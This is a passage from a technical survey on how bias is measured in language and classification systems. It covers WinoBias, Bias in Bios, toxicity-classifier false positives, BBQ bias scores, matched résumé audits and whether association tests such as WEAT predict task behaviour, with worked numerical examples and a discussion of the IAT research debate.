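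Zhao and colleagues scored each system with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines how many of its links are right with how many of the right links it finds. A system passes only if it does equally well on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences of both types. None of the three systems from that period passed:

| System | Type 1, pro | Type 1, anti | Type 2, pro | Type 2, anti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
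| Rules | 76.7 | 37.5 | 50.5 | 29.2 |
| Statistical | 66.7 | 56.0 | 73.0 | 57.4 |
| Neural | 76.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 | 75.2 |

The neural system's gap was about half as large on Type 2 sentences, where grammar gives the answer. The statistical system's gap was larger on these sentences, so the grammatical evidence doesn't help every system. The neural system showed very little bias on ordinary text. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders throughout a standard collection of documents, the system's F1 fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. They concluded that systems often ignore gender when they have enough other evidence, and described WinoBias as a deliberately difficult test.

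Researchers now disagree about whether Type 1 sentences have a right answer. Zhao and colleagues (2018) gave each one a right answer. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) treats them as ambiguous, because the pronoun could grammatically refer to either occupation, and measures accuracy only on Type 2 sentences. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), uses prompts with worked examples that give "Unknown" as the correct answer to an ambiguous sentence. An answer that was right under the 2018 rules could therefore count as an unsupported guess.

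Their bias measure avoids most of this problem. It is the difference between how often a model picks an occupation when the pronoun is male and when it is female. A model scores 0 if it always gives the answer Zhao and colleagues intended, or if it always answers "Unknown".

A coreference item with very little evidence works almost like an association test. Suppose a model has to decide whether a pronoun refers to a nurse or a farmer, and combines its evidence like this:

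odds of nurse over farmer = odds from the rest of the sentence × how much better the pronoun fits a nurse

Suppose also that "she" fits a nurse six times as well as a farmer, and "he" fits a farmer six times as well as a nurse. The table shows the resulting probability that the model links the pronoun to the nurse. The numbers are illustrative, and real models may combine evidence differently.

| Rest of the sentence | "she" | "he" | Gap |
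|---|---|---|---|
| Favours neither | 86% | 14% | 71 points |
| Favours the farmer by 100 to 1 | 5.7% | 0.2% | 5.5 points |

The answer depends entirely on the association between the pronoun and the job when there is no other evidence, but the association hardly matters when the other evidence is strong. The contrast is even greater if the model always names the more likely person, because the gap is then 100 points in the first row and zero in the second. In a real case of this, Rudinger and colleagues found that none of their three systems linked a female pronoun to "manager", although women were 38.5 per cent of managers in the United States.

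### Classifying biographies

For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. They took the occupation from each biography's first sentence, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and removed that sentence. They then trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest, and used the pronouns to infer each person's gender.

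One measure for an occupation classifier is the true positive rate for women minus the rate for men in each occupation. It is negative when the classifier recognises a smaller share of the women than of the men.

Their simplest classifier recognised 54.5 per cent of the female surgeons and 71 per cent of the male ones. Women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data. The illustrative counts below apply those rates to 1,000 surgeons.

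| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 146 | 854 |
| Recognised as surgeons | 80 | 606 |
| Missed | 66 | 248 |
| True positive rate | 55% | 71% |

The gap is about −16 points. Women also make up just under 12 per cent of the surgeons the classifier finds (80 of 686), down from 14.6 per cent, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than the profession contains. De-Arteaga and colleagues found the same pattern across occupations. For their three classifiers, the correlation between the gap and the percentage of women in the occupation was between 0.82 and 0.86.

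Deleting first names and words such as "she" and "his" made the gaps smaller, but the correlations remained between 0.71 and 0.74. Other words still carried information about gender. A separate classifier predicted the person's gender from the edited biographies with up to 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

A true positive rate gap can therefore arise because the classifier reacts to the pronouns, or because women and men describe themselves differently or specialise in different parts of the same occupation. To isolate the effect of the gendered words, De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped them within each biography and removed the first name. This changed the predicted occupation for 4.6 to 12.2 per cent of biographies, depending on the classifier. They cautioned that the swap doesn't show how the classifier would have treated the same person with the other gender,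 because much else in that person's life might also have been different.

### Flagging harmless comments

Toxicity classifiers flag rude or disrespectful comments so that a website can remove or review them. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported that early versions of one such classifier gave unreasonably high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The classifier had learned from comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, where the word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of comments overall, so it treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

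The relevant error here is a false positive, a harmless comment that the classifier flags. To measure it, Dixon and colleagues inserted identity terms into harmless and toxic templates, producing 77,000 test comments, half of them toxic. They then compared the false positive rate for each term t with the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

Here is an illustrative example with three terms.

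| Term | Harmless comments | Flagged | False positive rate | Distance from overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 200 | 60 | 30% | 14 points |
| Muslim | 200 | 30 | 15% | 1 point |
| heterosexual | 200 | 6 | 3% | 13 points |
| All | 600 | 96 | 16% | Sum: 28 points |

The formula adds up the distances, so testing more terms tends to give a higher score, and results from lists of different lengths aren't comparable. The total also doesn't show which group is harmed. In the example, "heterosexual" adds almost as much to the score as "gay" because the classifier flags comments about heterosexual people unusually rarely.

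The result also depends on where the operator sets the cut-off. Suppose harmless comments about gay people mostly score 0.6 and other harmless comments mostly score 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 produces a large gap in false positive rates, and a cut-off of 0.7 produces almost none. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed measures that need no cut-off. One is the probability that a random toxic comment from the rest of the data scores higher than a random harmless comment about the group. A low value means that many cut-offs would produce false positives for the group.

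A smaller shift in scores may leave that ranking intact. To detect such a shift, Borkan and colleagues also compare harmless comments about the group with other harmless comments. Ideally, each kind scores higher half the time.

The harm depends on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues gave the example of a classifier that scores every comment containing "gay" too highly. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss topics that involve the word. If a moderator reads every comment before it is published, starting with the highest scores, the same comments may appear sooner than others.

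### Answering questions about two people

In *BBQ*, Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) test question answering with 58,492 multiple-choice items, which they produced from 325 hand-written templates. The items cover nine kinds of social bias, including age, religion and disability. In one, the organisers of a book club are 78 and 22 years old, and the question is which of them was forgetful. The context comes in two versions:

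- The ambiguous context only introduces the two people, so the correct answer is "unknown".
- The disambiguated context adds that the 78-year-old greeted everyone while the 22-year-old couldn't remember some names, so the correct answer is the 22-year-old.

Each context also comes with the opposite question, about who was not forgetful. Without it, a model that tended to choose the phrase "78-year-old" whatever the question would appear biased about older people's memory.

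In an ambiguous context, every wrong answer attributes something to a person without evidence. Accuracy is harder to interpret in a disambiguated context. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which describes a Filipino version of the test, explains that low accuracy there need not indicate bias, because accuracy doesn't record whether the wrong answers followed the stereotype. Parrish and colleagues therefore added a bias score. For disambiguated contexts it is:

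s = 2 × (answers that match the stereotype / all answers other than "unknown") − 1

An answer matches the stereotype if it names the 78-year-old as forgetful or the 22-year-old as not forgetful. The score is 1 if every answer matches, −1 if none does, and 0 if half do. A model that answers everything correctly gets 0, because the correct answer matches the stereotype in exactly half of the items.

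For ambiguous contexts, the researcher applies the same formula to the ambiguous items and multiplies the result by the error rate:

s(ambiguous) = (1 − accuracy) × s

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 ambiguous questions, follows the stereotype in 30 and goes against it in 10. Then s is 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5. Multiplying s by the error rate, 0.4, gives a final score of 0.2, or 20 per cent. Parrish and colleagues included the error rate because biased answers do more harm when they are more frequent.

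The multiplication also combines how often a model guesses and which way it guesses into one score. A model that answers "unknown" to 98 of 100 questions and follows the stereotype in the other two scores only 2 per cent, although both guesses were stereotypical.

The formula is also undefined for a model that never names anyone, because the fraction becomes 0/0. *MASCRDM* (2026), which still uses both scores, avoids this by keeping the denominator at 1 or above. A model that answers "unknown" to everything then correctly scores 0 in ambiguous contexts, but in disambiguated contexts it scores −100 per cent, the same as a model that always contradicts the stereotype. The score is therefore best read alongside the number of "unknown" answers.

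The models tested in 2021 showed bias towards stereotypes mainly when the context was ambiguous. In ambiguous contexts, about 77 per cent of the errors made by UnifiedQA, the largest model Parrish and colleagues tested, matched the stereotype. When the context contained the answer, models were overall at most 3.4 percentage points more accurate if that answer matched the stereotype, but for gender the difference exceeded 5 points in most models.

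### Scoring matched applications

A matched audit needs no correct answer. The researcher takes a set of applications, makes two copies of each that differ only in the name, and has the model score both. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment tested human employers in a similar way. For application i, the paired difference is:

dᵢ = score with a name from group A − score with a name from group B

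The average of these differences is the audit's estimate of the bias. The scores below are illustrative.

| Application | Name from group A | Name from group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 80 | 2 |
| 2 | 45 | 44 | 1 |
| 3 | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| 4 | 91 | 88 | 3 |
| 5 | 58 | 59 | −1 |

The average difference is 1 point, while the applications' scores range from 44 to 91. If the two groups had sent different applications, that variation could easily have hidden a 1-point gap. Pairing removes the variation between applications because the researcher compares each application only with itself.

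Five pairs are still too few. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Here that is 1.58/√5, or about 0.7. With 500 pairs and the same spread, it would be about 0.07.

An average difference also doesn't determine how many people lose an opportunity. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 90, the name changes the outcome only for application 4. With a cut-off of 75, the name changes no one's outcome. An audit of a hiring system therefore needs to report selection rates as well as scores.

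A model could also pass a matched audit by giving every applicant the same score, which would be useless for choosing among them. Unlike the true positive rate gap, a matched audit doesn't measure whether the model recognises qualified people. It also leaves out differences in how women and men write their applications. But it isolates the effect of the name much better than comparing real applicants would.

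It is less certain what the name represents. BBQ includes names such as "Jermaine Washington" and "Donna Schneider". Switching between them would change both the apparent race and gender, as with John and Shaniqua in CrowS-Pairs, and possibly the apparent age. Other names suggest a religion, region or social class, as the Chilean surnames in Abdullah X's study do. Parrish and colleagues call names a "highly imperfect proxy" for race and gender, and analyse items with names separately from items with explicit labels. Some of the larger models they tested relied more on gender stereotypes when choosing between names such as "Robert" than when choosing between labels such as "man".

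Using several names for each group, matched as closely as possible on everything else they suggest, makes it less likely that a difference in the model's decisions comes from something other than group. It also helps the result generalise. Five hundred applications with the same two names give a precise estimate for those names but very little information about other members of either group.

### Changes that should not matter

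In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) altered the wording of Winogender in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. They added a clause about the beach, described one of the people as cruel or wise, or replaced "future payments" with "upcoming payments". They then counted how often a model's answer changed with the gender of the pronoun.

Some of these edits changed the ranking of the models. A SpanBERT model looked less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA on the original sentences, but more biased when Selvam and colleagues added an adjective before the occupation. They found similar effects in BiasNLI, which tests whether a model infers from "The doctor bought a bagel" that a man bought one. Negating the verbs ("did not buy") reduced one model's measured bias from 41.6 to 13.4.

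A possible explanation is that the models have tendencies unrelated to jobs. For example, a model that usually links "she" to the nearest person will change its answer when the distance changes, and Winogender will count the result as occupational bias. Selvam and colleagues recommend more varied sentences and a measure of uncertainty with each score. When they repeatedly drew a random tenth of BiasNLI's occupation list and scored three models on it, the models' score ranges overlapped considerably, so the ranking depended partly on which occupations they drew.

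Winogender also contains typing errors and paired sentences that aren't properly parallel, as Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found in *WinoPron*. Only 4 of Winogender's 120 templates used "him", "her" or "them" as an object, and all the models they tested resolved these pronouns less accurately than other forms. They corrected the sentences and wrote 240 more templates so that each grammatical form appeared equally often.

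Gautam and colleagues also tried to separate bias from a general inability to do the task. They considered only sentence pairs that a model resolved correctly with at least one pronoun. If the model failed on the same pair with another pronoun, they counted the failure as probable bias. This restriction matters most for weak models, which may fail on a sentence whatever the pronoun is.

The mix of people in the test data can change a result as much as the wording. Over 90 per cent of the nurses in Bias in Bios are women. Orgad and Belinkov tested one classifier on the original data and on versions with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. They measured the correlation across occupations between the classifier's gender gap and the percentage of women in the training data. For the gap in true positive rate, the correlation barely changed (0.78 to 0.75). For the gap in precision,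 which is the share of a classifier's "nurse" labels that are right, it went from 0.71 to −0.80 or −0.89, depending on how they balanced the data.

An example shows how the sign can reverse. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 per cent of female nurses and 60 per cent of male nurses, and wrongly labels 50 women and 20 men from other occupations as nurses.

| Test set | | Nurses | Recognised | Wrongly labelled nurse | Precision |
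|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Women | 900 | 810 | 50 | 94% |
| | Men | 100 | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Balanced | Women | 100 | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| | Men | 100 | 60 | 20 | 75% |

The classifier behaves the same way in both tests, with a true positive rate gap of 30 points in each. But its "nurse" labels are more reliable for women in the original data and for men in the balanced data.

This can mislead anyone who compares association scores with task scores. If a model's associations follow the percentage of women in each occupation, they could predict precision gaps well on one test set and predict the opposite of the actual gaps on the other. Orgad and Belinkov prefer balanced data for measuring a model's bias. Data with the original proportions better shows the errors users would see if real applicants had the same mix.

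Orgad and Belinkov also surveyed 36 papers, mostly on methods for reducing bias, and found that many used no task measure. The rest usually reported three or fewer and rarely explained the choice. Which measure matters most can depend on the task. In the imaginary CV filter that Orgad and Belinkov describe, for example, they would worry more about a gap in true positives than one in false positives.

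### Benchmarks that models nearly solve

Several older coreference tests have become easy, even for models far weaker than today's best. Gautam and colleagues measured an F1 of 97.5 for the largest FLAN-T5 model on Winogender and 88.8 on their corrected and expanded version. Sivakumar and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B was right on 99.0 per cent of the pro-stereotypical sentences in WinoBias Type 2 and 97.0 per cent of the anti-stereotypical ones.

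High accuracy limits how large a bias score can be. If a test has equal numbers of both kinds of sentence and a model averages 98 per cent accuracy, the gap can be at most 4 points, with 100 per cent on one kind and 96 on the other. Llama's gap was 2 points, compared with 13.5 for the neural system in 2018, but Llama still made three times as many errors on the anti-stereotypical sentences as on the pro-stereotypical ones. BBQ has the same limit, since a model with perfect accuracy scores 0 in both kinds of context.

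Scores this close to zero are also hard to correlate with other measures. With about 800 sentences of each kind, chance could move a 2-point gap by more than a point in either direction. If every model in a comparison has a gap between 0 and 2 points, much of the difference between the models may be noise, and an association test will seem to predict very little even if it predicts behaviour on harder cases.

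A low score on a nearly solved test shows that a model can follow clear evidence regardless of the pronoun, but not what it does when the evidence is weak. Changing the pronoun's gender changed the rate at which Llama 3 70B chose an occupation by an average of 2.7 percentage points on Type 2 sentences and 17.1 points on Type 1.

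## Theoretical reasons why an association may or may not reach a decision

Llama 3 70B's gender gap on WinoBias was about six times as large when grammar didn't determine whom the pronoun referred to as when it did. That fits the idea that models rely on associations when the evidence doesn't settle the answer. If a developer prompts a model without training it further, the model uses the same weights to link "nurse" with "she" as it does to resolve a pronoun or score an applicant. The association is therefore available when the model makes the decision, but it may have little or no effect on the result.

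### An association as one piece of evidence

A logistic model, a standard formula for turning a score into a probability, shows how the effect depends on the other evidence. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a system adds up everything that speaks for or against an applicant into a score z, and then computes:

P(favourable decision) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Suppose the model associates one group with success, and this association adds 0.4 to the score of anyone in that group.

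| Score from the other evidence | Without the association | With the association | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no evidence) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 10 points |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.917 | 3.6 points |
| 4 (strong evidence) | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.6 points |

The association adds 0.4 in every row, but the gap shrinks because the curve flattens as the probability approaches 1. BBQ's ambiguous and disambiguated contexts correspond roughly to the first and last rows. Even in the last row, the system rejects 1.8 per cent of strong applicants without the association and 1.2 per cent of those with it, so those without it are about one and a half times as likely to be rejected.

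An association test doesn't measure the 0.4. It measures the strength of a link, a, under its own conditions, while the decision also depends on how heavily the model relies on that link in the task at hand:

z = other evidence + w × a

If w is 0, the model has the association but doesn't use it. If training against discrimination has overcorrected, w could be negative, and the model would favour the group that its associations disfavour. Association scores can therefore predict which models have larger task gaps only if w is fairly similar across models or the differences in a outweigh the differences in w, and fine-tuning can change both a and w.

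In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each option so that software can act on the answer. The models answered yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, in versions that differed only in the person's stated gender. Five of the six significantly favoured women over men, by 0.05 to 0.10 on the scale of z, the same scale as the 0.4. The average probability of a favourable answer was at most 1.5 percentage points higher for women.

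### Cut-offs and top answers

Software usually has to turn a probability into a yes or a no. In the first row of the table, software with a cut-off of 0.55 rejects the applicant without the association and accepts the other, so a gap of 10 points leads to opposite decisions. With a cut-off of 0.7, it rejects both, so the gap has no effect on the decisions. In the last row, it accepts both at any cut-off up to 0.98.

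With the cut-off at 0.55, the association changes the outcome only for applicants whose other evidence adds up to a score between about −0.2 and 0.2. Two employers could therefore use the same model with the same cut-off and get different gaps in their selection rates, because one has more applicants in this range.

In Havinga's test, changing "man" to "woman" changed 34 to 110 of 3,150 top answers (1 to 3.5 per cent), depending on the model. Some of the changes in Jev's answers may be noise, because Jev, a closed model, doesn't always give the same answer to the same request. When Havinga sent Jev all 9,450 requests a second time, 135 of its top answers changed.

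An application that acts only on a model's top answer can also magnify a slight but consistent preference. Havinga had the models guess who wrote a child's phrase that contained no clue to gender. One model, clef-flash, gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 against "boy", but "girl" made up 89 per cent of its top answers that named either. A test that averages probabilities would therefore show a mild lean, even though an application using the top answers would record far more girls than boys.

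The makers of these models advise acting only on confident answers, but this has a mixed effect on bias. Havinga applied a confidence threshold to BBQ's ambiguous questions about gender. It removed many of the answers that named a person, but in three models it kept a larger proportion of the stereotyped answers than of the others. Among the answers that named someone, the stereotyped share rose from 76 to 85 per cent in one model and from 81 to 100 per cent in another, although only 16 of the second model's 43 answers passed. In a fourth model the share fell from 72 to 67 per cent. The rises probably occurred because the association also makes the model more confident in the answers it supports, so those answers clear the threshold more often.

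### Four groups and seven words

Cabello and colleagues make the more radical argument that associations and fairness can be completely independent, even in a system that uses its associations all the time. By fairness they mean that the system works equally well for users from different groups.

Their thought experiment has four groups of people, who live in the north, east, west and south and share a vocabulary of seven words. A classifier has to decide whether their language is positive, negative or neutral. The table gives the probability that each group uses each word.

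| Speakers | "northern" | "eastern" | "western" | "southern" | Negative word | Positive word | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| East | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| West | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| South | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose people from four regions never use the word for their own region, and each group uses the word for one other region as an insult. A classifier that learns from this data will associate all four regions with negative sentiment. It will also classify sentiment perfectly for all four groups, because the insults are negative.

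Suppose a developer tries to make the classifier fairer to northerners by removing the negative association from "northern". Northerners never say the word, so they gain nothing, whatever the set-up. Southerners do say it, and the classifier no longer recognises it as negative. If each text is a single word and the classifier guesses at random among the three sentiments when it meets "northern", its accuracy for southerners falls from 100 to about 83 per cent. If it guessed the most common sentiment instead, it would still choose "negative" and lose no accuracy.

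The correction would help northerners only if they used "northern" more than other people, or in a different way. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption, and they cite studies in which the opposite held. On Chinese social media, the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a user was a young woman. On Twitter, Democrats mentioned Trump and the Republican Party more often than Republicans did. Cabello and colleagues allow an exception for slurs that a group has reclaimed, such as "queer", but consider these too rare to create a general link.

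These examples show that the assumption can fail, but not that it usually does. The toxicity classifier that Dixon and colleagues studied gave high scores to "I am a gay man", a sentence that gay men are far more likely to write than other people. An association with the word "gay" could therefore make the classifier work worse for gay users.

The argument also covers only the people who write the text, but many decisions concern the people a text describes. Suppose an employer runs the same classifier over job references, and one reference mentions that the applicant is northern. The classifier counts the word against the applicant, whoever wrote the reference, so removing the association helps northerners. Pronoun resolution and matched applications both test decisions about the people described. Cabello and colleagues make this distinction when they discuss the coreference test in Goldfarb-Tarrant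 and colleagues' paper. That test compares sentences about women with sentences about men, whereas a test of fairness in Cabello and colleagues' sense would compare sentences written by women with sentences written by men.

They distinguish four quantities that researchers often treat as one:

| Quantity | Example of a question it answers |
|---|---|
| Association | Does the model link "nurse" with "she"? |
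| Performance on texts that mention a group | Does it resolve "she" as accurately as "he"? |
| Decodability of group membership | Can a classifier tell from the model's vectors whether a woman wrote the text? |
| Performance for users from a group | Does the model predict women's word choices as well as men's? |

Cabello and colleagues conclude from earlier studies and their own measurements on thirteen models that association is independent of both kinds of performance, and that decodability is independent of performance for users. The thought experiment supports only the claim that association is independent of performance for users. It leaves open the empirical question of whether association predicts how a model treats people in a text.

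### The dispute over the human test

WEAT and several later association tests imitate the Implicit Association Test (IAT), and psychologists have long disagreed about how well a person's IAT score predicts their behaviour.

*Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) combined 122 research reports covering 14,900 people. IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.274 with behaviour, judgements and physiological reactions. Questionnaires that asked people directly about their attitudes had a higher average correlation overall, at 0.361. For racial discrimination, the IAT had the higher correlation, at 0.236 compared with 0.117 for the questionnaires.

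*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) looked only at discrimination by race and ethnicity, and added newer studies. The average correlation was 0.14 for the IAT and 0.12 for the questionnaires, so the IAT had hardly any advantage. Stereotype versions of the test, the closest human equivalent of linking "nurse" with "she", had a correlation of only 0.03 with judgements about other people, compared with 0.16 for versions that measure general liking.

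Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) replied in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test* that most of the difference came from the choice of data. Oswald and colleagues had included correlations that nobody had a theoretical reason to expect, such as 33 between race IATs and treatment of White people. Under the 2009 review's rules, the newer data gave a correlation of 0.204 for race, close to the earlier figure. Greenwald and colleagues also argued that even small correlations matter to society if they affect many people at once or the same person repeatedly.

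A hypothetical example shows how both sides can find support in the same correlation. Suppose half of all employers score high on the test, half of all employers discriminate, and the correlation between the two is 0.15. Then 57.5 per cent of high scorers discriminate, compared with 42.5 per cent of low scorers. The test is poor at identifying which individual employers discriminate, but a difference of 15 percentage points across a whole economy would be large.

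In *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald and colleagues replied that such thought experiments rest on untested assumptions, and that IAT scores explain at most a small part of the variance in laboratory behaviour. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.14 explains about 2 per cent and one of 0.236 about 6 per cent.

More recent evidence favours the questionnaires. In *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, an adversarial collaboration (a study that researchers with opposing views design together), Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026) tested 2,114 White Americans on established laboratory measures of discrimination. After correcting for measurement error, they found that self-reported attitudes explained about 45 per cent of the variance and that indirect tests such as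 the IAT added about 2.5 per cent. Phipps, Hagger and Hamilton (2025), in *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior*, combined 1,108 studies on many kinds of behaviour. Implicit and explicit attitudes each had a small independent effect, and the effect of explicit attitudes was larger.

All of these are correlations. The main source on whether weakening an association changes behaviour is *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019), which covers 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Many procedures shifted people's scores on implicit tests, usually by a small amount, but most had trivial effects on behaviour. Exercises that directly weakened an association lowered implicit scores by 0.23 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.10. Procedures that made people feel threatened had a clear effect on behaviour (0.39)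 and almost none on implicit scores (0.05).

In the 63 samples with enough data, Forscher and colleagues found no sign that the change in implicit scores had caused the change in behaviour. They caution that measurement problems could have hidden such an effect. Most of the studies used a single short session. *Change the bias, change the behavior?*, a Washington University in St. Louis article published by Neuroscience News, quotes Lai as saying that the available research couldn't yet distinguish between the possible explanations.

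### From people to models

WEAT's resemblance to the IAT can't show that WEAT predicts a model's decisions, because the IAT itself predicts people's decisions only weakly. The results of Forscher and colleagues are also a reason for developers not to assume that lowering a model's association score makes its decisions fairer.

The argument about small effects applies more strongly to models than to people. Thousands of human recruiters have different leanings, some of which offset each other. If thousands of employers use one model, its leaning is the same in every decision. A small gap therefore matters more, but an association score is no better at predicting it.

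The human correlations don't carry over to language models, because they describe differences between people. With human participants, a correlation of 0.14 reaches statistical significance at about 200 people. Studies of language models often have far fewer data points. *Lost in Translation* (2026) compares ten models and notes that the effective sample size for a comparison between groups of models is ten, however many test items each model answers. A correlation as weak as the human one would almost certainly go undetected with ten models.

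Psychologists also disagree about the unit of comparison. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, defend the view that implicit bias is a feature of situations more than of individuals. This would explain why regional averages can be informative when one person's score is not. They were replying to *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, in which Connor and Evers argued that implicit bias probably belongs to individuals and that the tests measure it with a lot of error. Averaging over many people would then help simply because the errors cancel out.

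Measurement error takes a different form in models than in people. A person's IAT score can change considerably from one day to the next, while the open models that Havinga ran locally, one request at a time, repeated their answers exactly. Rewording the template can still change their scores, so repeatability doesn't make an association test accurate.

The theory behind the human test has no clear counterpart in models. Many psychologists distinguish automatic mental processes from deliberate ones, and expect the automatic ones to influence behaviour most when people lack the time or motivation to reflect. The IAT targets the automatic ones. A chat model sorts words between two people in the same way as it produces a score for an applicant, and the first answer is not necessarily less guarded than the second. Unlike psychologists studying people, however, researchers can change a model's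 weights or training data, run the same decisions again, and compare the results.

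## Correlations between association and task scores across models

The most direct way to check whether association scores predict task scores is to correlate the two across many models. Four studies published between 2020 and 2023 did this, using either static word vectors or models from the generation of BERT and GPT-2. None found a dependable relationship. However, their samples were small and their measurements noisy, and a later study that matched the two tests more closely found correlations of around 0.9 on one task.

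### Systems built on word vectors

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues needed many sets of word vectors with different amounts of bias, so they made their own. They trained vectors with two algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and then pushed the bias up or down in one of two ways:

- Before training, they removed sentences from the text. Deleting stereotypical ones such as "She was a talented housekeeper" lowers the bias, and deleting anti-stereotypical ones raises it. They removed less than 5 per cent of the text.
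- After training, they moved the finished vectors. Pushing "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst" lowers the bias, and the opposite raises it.

The researchers computed a WEAT effect size for each set of vectors. They then trained a coreference or hate speech system on top of the fixed vectors and measured its gaps in precision and in recall (the true positive rate). They trained hundreds of systems across all tasks and settings. The English WEAT lists compared male and female words on career and family, maths and arts, and science and arts. The task gaps were measured on WinoBias and on tweets aimed at different groups.

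| Task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, English, gender | Moderate positive | None |
| Hate speech, English, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Hate speech, Spanish, gender | None | Moderate negative for precision |
| Hate speech, Spanish, migrants | None overall | None overall |

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected coreference to show the clearest relationship, because WinoBias and the WEAT lists both involve careers. They suspect that fastText behaved less predictably because it builds each word's vector partly from the vectors of its fragments. The vector for "childish", for example, includes those for "child" and "ish", so changing one word's associations also affects other words that share its fragments.

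The result for English hate speech combines two opposite trends that cancelled out. Higher WEAT scores went with larger recall gaps when the word vectors were moved after training, but with smaller gaps when sentences were removed from the training data. Lowering the WEAT score could therefore have narrowed or widened the recall gap, depending on the method.

The direction of the gender gap in precision also depended on the choice of algorithm. The English hate speech system was 10 points more precise on tweets aimed at men than on tweets aimed at women when it used unmodified fastText vectors, but 4 points less precise when it used unmodified word2vec vectors from the same kind of Twitter data.

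The Spanish test needed new word lists because most of the words for science and for art in the existing translation of WEAT were grammatically feminine, such as "ciencia" and "escultura". Words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of the words with pairs such as "científico" and "científica". They still found it hard to produce Spanish vectors with a wide range of bias, so most of the data points lay close together.

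They concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in removing bias. They counted 34 papers published at the field's main conferences since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version, SEAT.

### Nineteen language models

Cao and colleagues made a similar comparison across 19 pre-trained language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, XLNet and GPT-2. Their main association tests were CEAT, which uses word vectors in real sentences, and a version of Kurita and colleagues' log probability method. They also used StereoSet.

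The study used six task measures. Two measured how often a classifier, fine-tuned for the study to detect toxic comments or hate speech, flagged harmless text that mentioned a group. The other four came from BOLD, a collection of sentence openings from Wikipedia that mention or allude to a group. A model continued each opening, and automatic classifiers rated the result for toxicity, sentiment, stereotypes and "regard", meaning how favourably it portrayed the group.

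Each model received a separate score for every group, such as Asian, Black and White people. Cao and colleagues used the variance of these scores as the model's overall bias, so a positive correlation means that models with more unequal associations also had more unequal results on the task. These are the correlations for toxicity and sentiment, with "log" standing for the log probability method:

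| Task measure | Gender, CEAT | Gender, log | Race, CEAT | Race, log | Religion, CEAT | Religion, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | −0.12 | 0.26 | −0.06 | −0.37 | 0.28 | −0.37 |
| Hate speech detection | −0.12 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Toxicity of written text | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.41 | −0.34 | 0.19 | −0.53 |
| Sentiment of written text | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.30 | −0.42 | −0.58 |

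Eleven of the 24 correlations are positive and thirteen are negative. The two rows on written text cover only 12 models, because Cao and colleagues left out seven that were unsuited to writing. To be significant, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 in either direction with 19 models and 0.58 with 12. Only three do (0.73, 0.67 and −0.58), and chance alone would produce about one significant result among the 24. None of the correlations between StereoSet and the ratings for stereotypes and regard was significant.

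The negative correlations for religion are the most surprising result because they suggest that models with more equal associations wrote more unequal text. This is partly because some of the BOLD sentence openings about religion already contained toxic or stereotyped content, which would lead any model to write worse text about certain groups. When Cao and colleagues filtered these openings out, the correlation between CEAT and sentiment rose from −0.42 to 0.11.

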